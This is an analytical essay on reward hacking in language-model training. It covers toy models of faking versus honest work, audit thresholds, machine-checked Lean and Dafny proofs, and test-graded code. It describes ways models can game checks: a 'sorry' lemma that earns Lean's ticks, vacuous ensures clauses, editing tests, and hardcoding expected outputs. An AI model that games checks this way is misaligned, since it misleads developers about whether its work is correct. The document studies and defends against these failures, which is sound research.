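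The interpretation is also wrong in general, because the qualities compete for the same effort. Suppose a developer cares equally about agreeableness, accuracy and candour about uncertainty, giving each a weight of 1, while the reward weights them 3, 1.2 and 0. If λ is one half, the indices are 2, 1.1 and 0.5. Under this interpretation, the 1.1 means that accuracy gets slightly too much effort. But if each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the best response puts 73% of the effort into agreeableness, 5% into candour and only 22% into accuracy, which should have received a third.

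A more serious limitation is that the index leaves out how much effort each quality takes to produce. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their ranking can fail when the effort differs, and give the example that formatting takes little effort and factual accuracy much more. Such a difference is usually present when faking is tempting. The index can show where the reward departs from the developer's aims, but predicting how a worker would respond also requires knowing the effort involved.

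Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under assumptions they say no alignment researcher should deny. The most questionable assumption is that an evaluation with fewer dimensions than the work itself must leave some quality unrewarded. Freivalds' test returns only yes or no, yet its result depends on every entry of the matrix. Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that a single score could cover everything, and reply that it can push the model in only one direction. That is enough if the direction is right, and a score equal to the weighted sum of all the qualities would cause no distortion. The proof works only if some qualities don't affect the score. That is plausible for essays but false for a complete check, and Wang and Huang themselves make an exception for formal verification.

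The same problem affects their claim about AI agents that use tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so if each pair can fail in its own way, graders with a modest budget can inspect a smaller fraction of the possible faults as tools are added. But a test of the final result covers every fault that affects the result, however many pairs there are. Whether such a test exists depends more on the task than on the number of tools.

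### How effort enters training

Both theories are about someone who can't do everything. Kleinberg and Raghavan use a fixed budget of effort, and note that penalizing effort would lead to the same behaviour. Ordinary reward training neither limits nor penalizes effort, apart from capping answer length, so effort usually matters only indirectly.

Effort affects which answers the model samples. If it writes eight answers to each question, a trick that it uses in 5% of answers appears at least once for about a third of the questions. A trick that it uses once in ten thousand answers appears for fewer than one question in a thousand, so training can rarely reward it.

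The effort a correct answer requires also affects how often honest attempts succeed. If a derivation has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole derivation is right only 36% of the time. With forty steps, this falls to 13%. A bluff doesn't require twenty correct steps, so it may be accepted far more often. This is probably the main way that training shifts towards faking when correct answers take a lot of work to produce.

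Finally, developers can deliberately penalize effort. Suppose honest answers take 10,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models write in) and earn an average reward of 0.8, while fakes take 500 tokens and always earn 1. A penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens lowers the average for honest answers to 0.7 and for fakes to 0.995. Developers may intend the penalty to discourage padding, but here it widens the advantage of faking from 0.2 to almost 0.3. It would narrow that advantage on a task where the fakes were long and the honest answers short.

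### A model with three strategies

The AI safety group Geodesic has published a toy model of how these influences interact. A policy chooses among three strategies: honest work, faking and failing. Honest work solves 80% of the tasks, so its average reward is 0.8. Faking always gets a reward of 1, and failing gets 0. Each strategy has an adjustable number θ, and the policy chooses it with probability e^θ divided by the sum of e^θ over all three strategies (a *softmax*). A training step changes each θ in proportion to the strategy's probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the current average reward.

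Suppose the policy starts with 30% honest work, 5% faking and 65% failing. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.29. The update for honest work is 0.30 × (0.8 − 0.29) = 0.153, and the update for faking is 0.05 × (1 − 0.29) = 0.036. Faking has the larger advantage, but honest work is six times as common, so its update is about four times as large.

Once failures have disappeared, training starts to replace honest work with faking, even when honest work is nineteen times as common. With 95% honest work and 5% faking, the average reward is 0.81, which is more than the 0.8 that honest work earns. The update for honest work is now 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.81) = −0.0095, and the update for faking is +0.0095.

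Faking can take a long time to overtake honest work. If we apply the updates as they stand, honest work rises from 30% to 84% in ten steps, while faking stays at about 5%. By step 50, honest work is at 95% and faking has fallen to 3.5%. Faking starts to gain on honest work at about this point, when fakes become roughly twice as common as failures. It is still only about 5% of answers at step 100, but it overtakes honest work around step 180 and reaches about 80% by step 200. A developer who stopped at step 100 would have good reason to be pleased with the result, and no warning that faking would dominate after another hundred steps.

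The outcome depends heavily on the starting mix. If honest work and faking each start at 17.5%, their first updates are 0.085 and 0.120, so faking leads from the beginning. Chance also matters when training uses a few sampled answers instead of exact averages, as it does in practice. Geodesic found that sampled runs from the same starting point could end differently. Some starting points that led to honest work with exact averages led to faking in some sampled runs, because a few fakes happened to turn up early.

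Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that in models of this type, every strategy that earns less than the best one eventually disappears. They also proved that if two strategies tie for best, the one that was more common at the start keeps increasing its lead. So if honest work solved every task, faking could start at 5% and never catch up, even if it took a thousandth of the effort. If honest work fails even slightly more often than faking, it eventually disappears, and the starting probabilities only determine how long that takes.

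In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) treated the delay as a problem, because they worried that a common, mediocre answer would hold back a rare, excellent one. In their simulations, the mediocre answer earned 0.8, the best answer earned 1 and everything else earned −1. The policy first settled on the mediocre answer, and it stayed there longer when the best answer was rarer at the start. They proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long. The delay is useful when the answer that earns the most is a fake, because the policy then takes longer to settle on the fake.

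They also proved that wrong rewards hardly matter over a training run of fixed length if they apply only to answers that are rare enough at the start. This supports the idea that fakes that are hard to produce are safe because the model rarely tries them. But the guarantee is fragile, because the highest starting probability their bound allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

Partial credit can teach a model to do only part of a task. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions in the same response, one of which might be to start with a verb. When each instruction earned half a point and one was much easier at the start of training, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, because that was enough to earn some reward. Rewarding only responses that followed both instructions could teach it both. In other cases, partial credit worked well.

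A grader's overall accuracy is therefore also a weak predictor of how well training with it will work. The same grading mistake can be disastrous for a model that often produces the misgraded answer but irrelevant if the model never produces it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with thirteen reward models each, and compared how well the reward models ranked answers with how much the language models improved. The correlation stayed below 0.4, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that should be harmless in theory.

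### Do language models behave like this?

Language models don't have separate settings for different behaviours, but Barzdukas and colleagues built some that nearly do. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B, which Alice refuses to answer.

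The model still retained the answers. Training had selected between two of its existing behaviors, much as in the toy model. But the researchers had deliberately given the model both behaviors and kept them clearly separate, whereas honest work and bluffing share most of their vocabulary, knowledge and style, so training one also changes the other.

Some evidence from more realistic training suggests that the starting point matters. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), researchers trained a model to carry out tasks on a computer's command line. When the model had first learned from a narrow set of demonstrations, reinforcement learning improved its results on the kind of tasks it was training on but worsened them on other kinds of tasks. When the demonstrations were more diverse, the same reinforcement learning improved results on those other tasks. The researchers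 call the decline consistent with reward hacking, though it could also be ordinary overfitting.

The three-strategy model leaves out several influences. Cruz, Pona and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* that training tends to make models rely on features they can easily extract, which may favour simple fakes. Developers also often penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point. The size of raters' errors matters too, as does training on many tasks at once, for which *Physics of RL* offers a toy model.

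### How accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya and colleagues' theory of RLVR allows answers to influence each other. They assume that the grader accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of all answers that the grader accepts, and let q, the *hacked share*, be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 30% to 45%, the developer sees the reward go up, but the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 38.5%.

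To find out when q grows, they divide the answers into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. For each group there is a direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call these directions G for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, the hacked share grows whenever

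(H − G)·(G − N) + q × |H − G|² > 0.

The first term is the *leakage*. It is positive if moving the model from rejected towards correct answers also tends to move it from correct answers towards accepted errors. The second term, the *hack bias*, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows. If the leakage is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, the hacked share falls.

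In the simplest softmax case, with one answer in each group, the condition means only that accepted errors grow relative to correct answers if they are already more common. Since both earn a reward of 1 here, this agrees with the result that the more common of two equally rewarded strategies increases its lead.

Moya and colleagues also simulated a policy with eight questions and 48 possible answers to each, in which they could set the two terms. At the start of one set of runs, the leakage was −1 and the hack bias was 4q, so the hacked share should grow from any starting value above 25%. When the hacked share started at 50%, correct answers declined throughout. When it started at 30%, correct answers rose at first and then declined, although the grader accepted more and more answers. When it started at 10%, both correct answers and acceptance rose throughout the simulation.

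More surprisingly, the rejected answers also mattered. Moya and colleagues started each run with a hacked share of 30% and varied only the features of the rejected answers. One feature separated the two kinds of accepted answer, averaging −1 for correct answers and +1 for accepted errors. When rejected answers averaged −1.5, beyond the correct ones, the leakage was positive and correct answers soon declined. At −0.5, the leakage was negative but weaker than the hack bias, and correct answers declined later. At +0.5, the negative leakage outweighed the hack bias and correct answers kept rising. This makes sense because training pushes the model away from rejected answers and whatever resembles them. On hard tasks, a failed honest attempt probably looks much more like a successful one than like a bluff, so punishing it may discourage honest work in general.

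The formula describes only the current moment, since the directions change during training. It also treats training as perfectly smooth, although small discrete steps gave almost the same results in simulations. In practice, developers can't calculate the hacked share or the leakage without knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

### Why the training record isn't enough

Moya and colleagues proved that no signal in the training record, such as an unusual jump in the reward, can reliably reveal accepted errors. The record includes every question, answer and reward, as well as the model's parameters and gradients at every step.

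The proof compares two possible worlds, one where every answer the grader accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. Both worlds start with the same model and the same random choices, so the model samples the same first answers, the grader gives them the same rewards, and training makes the same update. Every later step is identical for the same reason. Any alarm that goes off in one world therefore also goes off in the other, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

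Knowing that accepted errors exist doesn't help us find them. We can again compare two worlds, this time with the labels swapped, so that every accepted answer that is correct in one is wrong in the other. Any guess about whether a particular accepted answer is correct will be wrong in one of the two worlds. For the same reason, no adjustment to training based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers. This includes penalties for drifting from the starting model, which limit how far the model moves, whether toward correct answers or toward accepted errors.

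These results concern what can be guaranteed when we know nothing about the task beyond what the grader accepts. A person who understands the question can often see that one of the recorded answers is nonsense, but that person is using knowledge the grader lacked. More logging or better statistical methods can therefore help only when combined with some independent idea of what a correct answer looks like.

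### Audits during training

The obvious source of such knowledge is an audit, a proper check of whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues tested audits on the task described earlier, in which a model must replace digits and the grader checks only the last two. Before reinforcement learning, 30.5% of the model's answers to test questions were correct and 39.1% were accepted errors. Ordinary training reduced correct answers to about 2%.

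The researchers used audits to estimate how changing the parameters would affect the probability of accepted errors, then added a correction in the direction that would reduce it. The final answers were correct 98.4% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, and 96.1% of the time when a random quarter were.

Suppressing accepted errors can suppress correct answers too, because both depend on the same parameters. So they also tried removing the part of the correction that would slow the growth in acceptance. If acceptance keeps growing as before and accepted errors decline, correct answers have to increase. This version learned faster, reaching 85% correct after five rounds compared with 66% for the plain correction. Its final accuracy was no better, at 97.2% with full audits and 95.2% with a quarter of the audits, which was only 72 in a run of 320 answers.

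These results are impressive for so few audits, but the task was unusually favourable. The auditor never made a mistake. The prompts also offered one obvious trick, copying the hint, so catching it on one question taught the model to avoid it on all the others. On a task with a hundred different tricks, 72 audits might not catch every one. Random auditing also helped. In the simulated policy, where the researchers audited a fixed set of possible answers, many accepted errors survived if the set was small.

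How many audits would it take to make faking unprofitable? Suppose honest work earns s on average, and the grader accepts a fake with probability e. An auditor checks a random share a of the accepted answers and recognises every fake. An accepted fake earns 1 if nobody audits it and −c if somebody does. On average, faking then earns

e × [(1 − a) − ac] = e × [1 − a(1 + c)].

This is less than s when a > (1 − s/e)/(1 + c). With s = 0.6, e = 0.9 and c = 1, the threshold for a is one in six. If a caught fake only loses its reward (c = 0), the threshold rises to one in three. With a penalty of c = 5, it falls to one in eighteen.

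Rare audits can work if the penalties are heavy. Moya and colleagues similarly audited only some of the answers and weighted each detected fake by one divided by the probability of an audit. With a quarter of the answers audited, each detected fake counted four times. But rare, large corrections make training noisier.

The threshold also rises as the task gets harder. If honest work earns only 0.2 and everything else stays the same, auditors have to check 39% of accepted answers instead of 17%. Harder tasks are often also the ones that take longest to audit. If honest work succeeds at least as often as faking, the formula requires no audits.

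Passing the threshold makes honest work the better strategy in the long run, but faking can still grow at first if it is common enough. Suppose the policy starts with 5% honest work, 60% faking and 35% failing, and auditors check one accepted answer in five with c = 1. The average reward is 0.54 for faking and 0.6 for honest work, but only 0.354 across all three strategies. Both therefore grow, and the first update is larger for faking (0.112) than for honest work (0.012). If auditors check half of the accepted answers, the average reward for faking is zero and faking declines from the first step. A developer who starts auditing only after faking has become common may therefore need many more audits than the threshold requires.

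Real auditors also miss some fakes. If they recognise only a fraction d of the fakes they check, the share of accepted answers they must audit is the threshold divided by d. In the example with a threshold of one in six, auditors who miss half of the fakes have to check one accepted answer in three. If they recognise fewer than one fake in six, faking is still worthwhile at that penalty even if they audit every accepted answer.

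## Mathematical proofs, checked by machine and by readers

If a program could check every step of every answer, there would be no need for auditors who check one answer in four and miss some of the fakes. Such programs exist for mathematics. Much of the recent AI work uses Lean, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them.

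### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof that the square of every even number is even is a function that takes a number n and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that n² is even. Given 6 and a proof that 6 is even, it returns a proof that 36 is even. It can't be applied to 7 because there is no proof that 7 is even, and a persuasive paragraph arguing that 7 is even is not an object of the required type.

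Lean's *kernel* is the part that checks types. *What is the kernel?* explains that its developers keep it small to make it more trustworthy. Everything else in Lean has to go through it. People usually write proofs with the help of *tactics*, programs that search for the details. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, nobody needs to trust these programs, however complicated they are, because they have to produce a proof in the kernel's language. Nobody needs to trust a language model that writes proofs either, because it gets no credit for a proof with a gap, however much it guesses or copies.

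For a fixed statement, a model can fake a proof only by finding a fault in the checking software. If fakes never succeed during training, honest work earns the most reward even when only one honest attempt in a hundred succeeds. Training may be slow because the checker rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects nonsense, but there is no easier strategy for the model to learn.

All this assumes that the developer runs the right check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. In everyday use, Lean shows two blue ticks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. But the ticks also appear if the theorem relies on a lemma whose proof is just "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing proof. A model rewarded for the ticks could move the whole difficulty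 into a lemma, write "sorry" as its proof, and derive the theorem from it in one line.

Another command lists everything a theorem assumes, which exposes this trick. For proofs from an untrusted source, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off environment, confirms that its statement and definitions match that file, and checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

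Even comparator isn't perfect. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and a kernel bug let it through. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* says that Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Until such a bug is fixed, it can make a hard theorem as easy to fake as a simple one. The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and sensibly ranks them first by how few invalid ones they accept.

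### Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that dozens of agents running one of its models had written a complete Lean proof, 13 million lines long, in eleven days that August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

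The agents worked on a platform that split the proof into 29,511 theorems and checked each one assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. Such checks can miss circular reasoning. If theorem A relies on B and B relies on A, both can pass although nobody has proved either. The team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform, built it as a single project, and ran comparator and a second kernel on the result. On the night the agents finished the proof on the platform, one of them warned its readers about the gap in the platform's checks and described the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

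Building the whole proof takes just under six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem at Imperial College London, tried this at Anthropic's request and described it in a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a bigger one. All this computing replaces months of work by some of the few people able to follow the argument.

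The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, using ordinary argument, which sometimes misled them. One agent approved a lemma because it thought it could cancel a map from both sides of an equation. When another agent objected, the first found that the cancellation was on the wrong side and the lemma was false. In another case, a reviewer argued that a lemma was true, and another agent refuted it by working out an example. The kernel would have rejected any proof of these lemmas, so the mistakes could waste effort but couldn't make the final theorem wrong.

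The other large project of 2026 concerned the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of agents wrote in 24 days under its staff's direction. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, maps the proof and its 2.05 million declarations.

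The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were typos, mistakes in tables or forgotten assumptions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The Chinese outlet Huxiu, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), traces the error to a 1986 argument that relied on a false claim, to which the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. The theorem is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, and Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to prove it another way.

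Expert readers missed an honest mistake from 1986 for forty years, so there is little reason to expect readers to catch mistakes that training has selected for being hard to notice.

### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant to prove. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but omits the condition that a, b and c are positive. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false version.

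A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version tests whether two primes add up to a number by subtracting that number from their sum and checking that the result is zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and 3 and 3 pass the test for 20 and for every larger even number. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, although 3 + 3 was the right answer for only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis examined.

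So how hard it is to fake a result depends heavily on who writes the statement. A model that writes its own can choose an easy one and give it an impressive name, but it can't do this if somebody else fixes the statement beforehand. Fixing the statement was simple for Fermat's Last Theorem, because it takes one line and uses only concepts from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked.

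The agents had more freedom with the intermediate theorems, and they proved several famous ones, such as Ribet's and Mazur's, only in the special cases they needed. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare a selection of these intermediate results with the original papers, and found many that were narrower but no mathematical errors. The narrower versions don't weaken the final theorem, but someone who saw "Ribet" in the code might wrongly assume that Lean had checked Ribet's theorem in full. The project's documentation warns against citing the results that way.

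Even the final statement of the classification is hard to check. Buzzard reports that it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the *sporadic groups*, the 26 simple groups that don't belong to any infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's agents had managed to prove it. The proof is useful evidence because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved. But the proof doesn't rule out definitions that accidentally let every group onto the list, which would make the theorem trivial.

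People can also misunderstand what a Lean file checks. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

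A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, so the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem still holds, but a reader has to check the written argument.

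They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt. This result covers every possible text, just as Turing's covers every possible program. The author of a particular text can often clear up an ambiguity if somebody asks.

### Programs with a proof attached

A program can also come with a machine-checked proof. The statement being proved is the specification, a description of what the program should do. In the programming language Dafny, programmers can write an *ensures clause*, or postcondition, which is a condition that a function's result must satisfy. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove that the code always satisfies it.

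*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program can pass this check without doing its job. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. If it has no ensures clause, Dafny still checks things such as whether the function terminates, but not whether it returns the right number. A separate specification file that defines "largest" perfectly does not help, because nothing connects the code to the definition. The clause may also refer to a definition that is too weak. If the definition only requires a result of at least zero, a function that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

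They therefore measure *acceptance* by the verifier, *binding* of the proof to the specification, and *fidelity* of the specification to what the user wanted. They call these "failure surfaces" because a program can fail at any of them.

Their test for binding is a small program that takes less than a hundredth of a second per component. A function passes if at least one of its ensures clauses mentions a name that the specification defines. The test wrongly rejects some functions and wrongly accepts others. For example, a clause saying that the result equals 2x fully specifies a doubling function, but the function fails if that is its only clause and it doesn't use a name from the specification. A function also passes when its clause uses such a name but the definition behind the name is simply "true".

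Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of writing Python programs via Dafny. They ran ten attempts at each problem in three collections of programming exercises. The last two columns of the table are percentages of the accepted programs.

| Exercises | Attempts | Accepted by the verifier | Any ensures clause | Bound to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
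| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no ensures clause. The model was probably not trying to cheat, since the example in its prompt had none either. The example did include expected outputs, but Dafny assumes these during verification rather than proving them. A program with an empty proof can still be correct. On HumanEval, 92.6% of attempts passed the standard tests. On LiveCodeBench v6, only 55.2% did, although the verifier accepted 92.2%.

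Programs with an ensures clause passed the tests less often than those without, by 6.5 to 14 percentage points. If that pattern held in training, a reward for passing tests could train models to write fewer specifications. But the gap may exist only because models write more specifications for harder problems, and the study can't rule this out.

The team also built its own system, VCG, in which one agent writes the specification, another writes the code and a third keeps repairing the proof until the verifier accepts it. In an early audit, about 27% of accepted components failed the binding test, though the records needed to confirm this figure are missing. In one, a clause required only that the result be at least zero, and the code set it to zero. The team then made the binding test compulsory, so every verified component passed it.

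That didn't solve the problem. In one collection of Rust programming exercises, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) in another. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in translating Dafny into Rust or mistakes in the tests.

A more direct way to check fidelity is to turn the postcondition into a program and test whether it accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. In the second collection, 1,316 programs had a proof and no failed tests, but only 535 of them (41%) passed a set of checks that included this one.

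The study shows how little a model that writes its own specification would have to do to pass the different checks. The model can satisfy the verifier by leaving out the ensures clause, and the binding test only requires it to mention a name. Checking the postcondition against wrong outputs is harder to get around, but it only covers mistakes that somebody thought to include. The study used a single model and didn't train it, so it doesn't show how models would respond to rewards for verified code.

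Models do better on fidelity when people specify the intended behaviour first. For *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models C functions with descriptions of what they should do, and asked for everything else that the verifier VeriFast needs. The models preserved the intended conditions in 92% of cases, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. In the Dafny results, by contrast, nearly everything passed but hardly anything referred to a specification. The comparison is rough because the tools and models differ, and newer models would presumably pass verification more often. The 8% of cases in which models did not preserve the conditions still matter if a developer rewards models for passing verification, because changing the conditions may be easier than proving that the code meets them.

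Even experts often write partial specifications. In one of the study's examples, a function adds a number to the end of a list. Its 16 lines of code need 34 lines of annotations, and the verifier proves that the function uses memory safely and returns a list without loops. A function that returned the original list unchanged would satisfy the same conditions. The proof is still useful because memory errors are a serious problem, but it doesn't show that the function adds the number.

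### Proofs for human readers

Most proofs are still written in ordinary language, and how hard it is to make an incorrect one look correct depends on the reader. A large prize offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 incorrect proofs in the first year. Most presumably convinced only the people who wrote them. Wiles's first attempt, in 1993, was much more convincing. Several mathematicians examined it intensively for two months before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

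AI-written papers can contain the same kind of mistake. Three papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which had Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error. We can't calculate the rate of convincing but wrong proofs from such cases, because they include only the mistakes somebody has found, and more convincing mistakes are less likely to be found.

Readers also can't check proofs as fast as models can write them. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Experts can take months to check a single new result. A developer who wants to train a model on thousands of written proofs therefore needs another grader, and a natural choice is a second model.

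The Chinese company DeepSeek took this approach with DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. It trained a grader on proofs that experts had scored. The grader had to list the problems in each proof and give a score, and it was rewarded for matching the experts' scores. But it could give a flawed proof the right score while listing problems that didn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, and made that model's verdict part of the grader's reward. The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess its own work, and it received more reward for reporting its mistakes than for falsely claiming that a proof was correct.

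As with Christiano's software flaws, the second model only has to confirm the errors the grader reports. But this mainly guards against invented errors. If the grader misses a mistake and passes the proof, the second model has nothing to check. DeepSeek could reduce this risk by grading the same proof many times, since one of the attempts might find the mistake. That helps with mistakes the grader catches occasionally, but not with those it never catches, and a model trained against the grader earns full reward despite them.

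## Code graded by tests and problems graded by final answers

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct, but many come with tests. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. This usually takes a fraction of a second and requires no judgement, so developers can grade millions of attempts during training. But passing a test is evidence about only one input, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try.

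### How wrong code passes

Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises leap years. The tests check that it returns "yes" for 2000, 2012 and 2024, and "no" for 2019 and 2023. Leap years are divisible by 4, but years divisible by 100 count only if they are also divisible by 400. A function that only checks divisibility by 4 passes all five tests but is wrong about 1900 and 2100. A function that looks the year up in the list 2000, 2012, 2024 also passes, but is wrong about every other leap year.

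Random tests would quickly expose the list. The calendar repeats every 400 years, with 97 leap years in each cycle. The list is wrong about 94 of them, so testing ten randomly chosen years would reveal an error 93% of the time. The divisible-by-4 rule is wrong about only three years in 400, so a hundred random tests would miss the mistake 47% of the time, and catching it 95% of the time would take about 400 tests. Someone who knows the calendar could catch it with a single test, for 1900. On a hard task, knowing where solutions are likely to go wrong may take almost as much expertise as solving it.

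Freivalds' test for matrix products also relies on chance, but it combines all the entries at random, so any error has at least an even chance of showing up. Ordinary tests don't guarantee this, even with full *test coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. For example, a single test covers all of the one-line divisible-by-4 rule, even though the program is missing a line it needs.

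If a model can see the tests for a leap-year function, it can list the expected answers without knowing what a leap year is. If the tests are hidden, code that guesses at random passes ten yes-or-no tests only about once in 1,024 tries. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes two graders that can reward code that doesn't do the task. One runs only visible tests, and the other accepts whatever the program prints as evidence of success. The paper proposes looking for such faults before training by *fuzzing* the grader, or feeding it many generated inputs to find ones it mishandles.

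A model working as an agent with access to the files may also be able to change the tests instead of the code. To measure how often models exploit tests, ImpossibleBench uses tasks that can't be solved honestly, so a model can pass only by cheating.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts and found none of them ready to use, including the four that had passed the tests. Only one of those four got the core function wrong, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that each would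 take another 26 minutes to fix, a third of the time a person had needed for the whole task.

Attempts that failed the tests had these other problems about as often as attempts that passed, though 15 attempts are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The model couldn't see the tests, so it couldn't tailor its code to them. But in several runs it found the original developer's solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs.

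METR (2026) made a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below test pass rates, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

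The reviewers rejected some changes for poor style and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. Only the second kind are accepted errors in the strict sense. A model that writes messy code hasn't faked anything the tests measure. But tests don't reward tidy code, so training on tests alone does little to teach a model to write it.

METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what models can do. They had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers, and better prompts might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best. The maintainers' rejection of nearly a third of the human changes also shows that expert review is noisy. (People also approve wrong programs, as an experiment in the next section shows.)

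### Tests that reject correct code

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, even though three experts had approved every problem when OpenAI built the benchmark.

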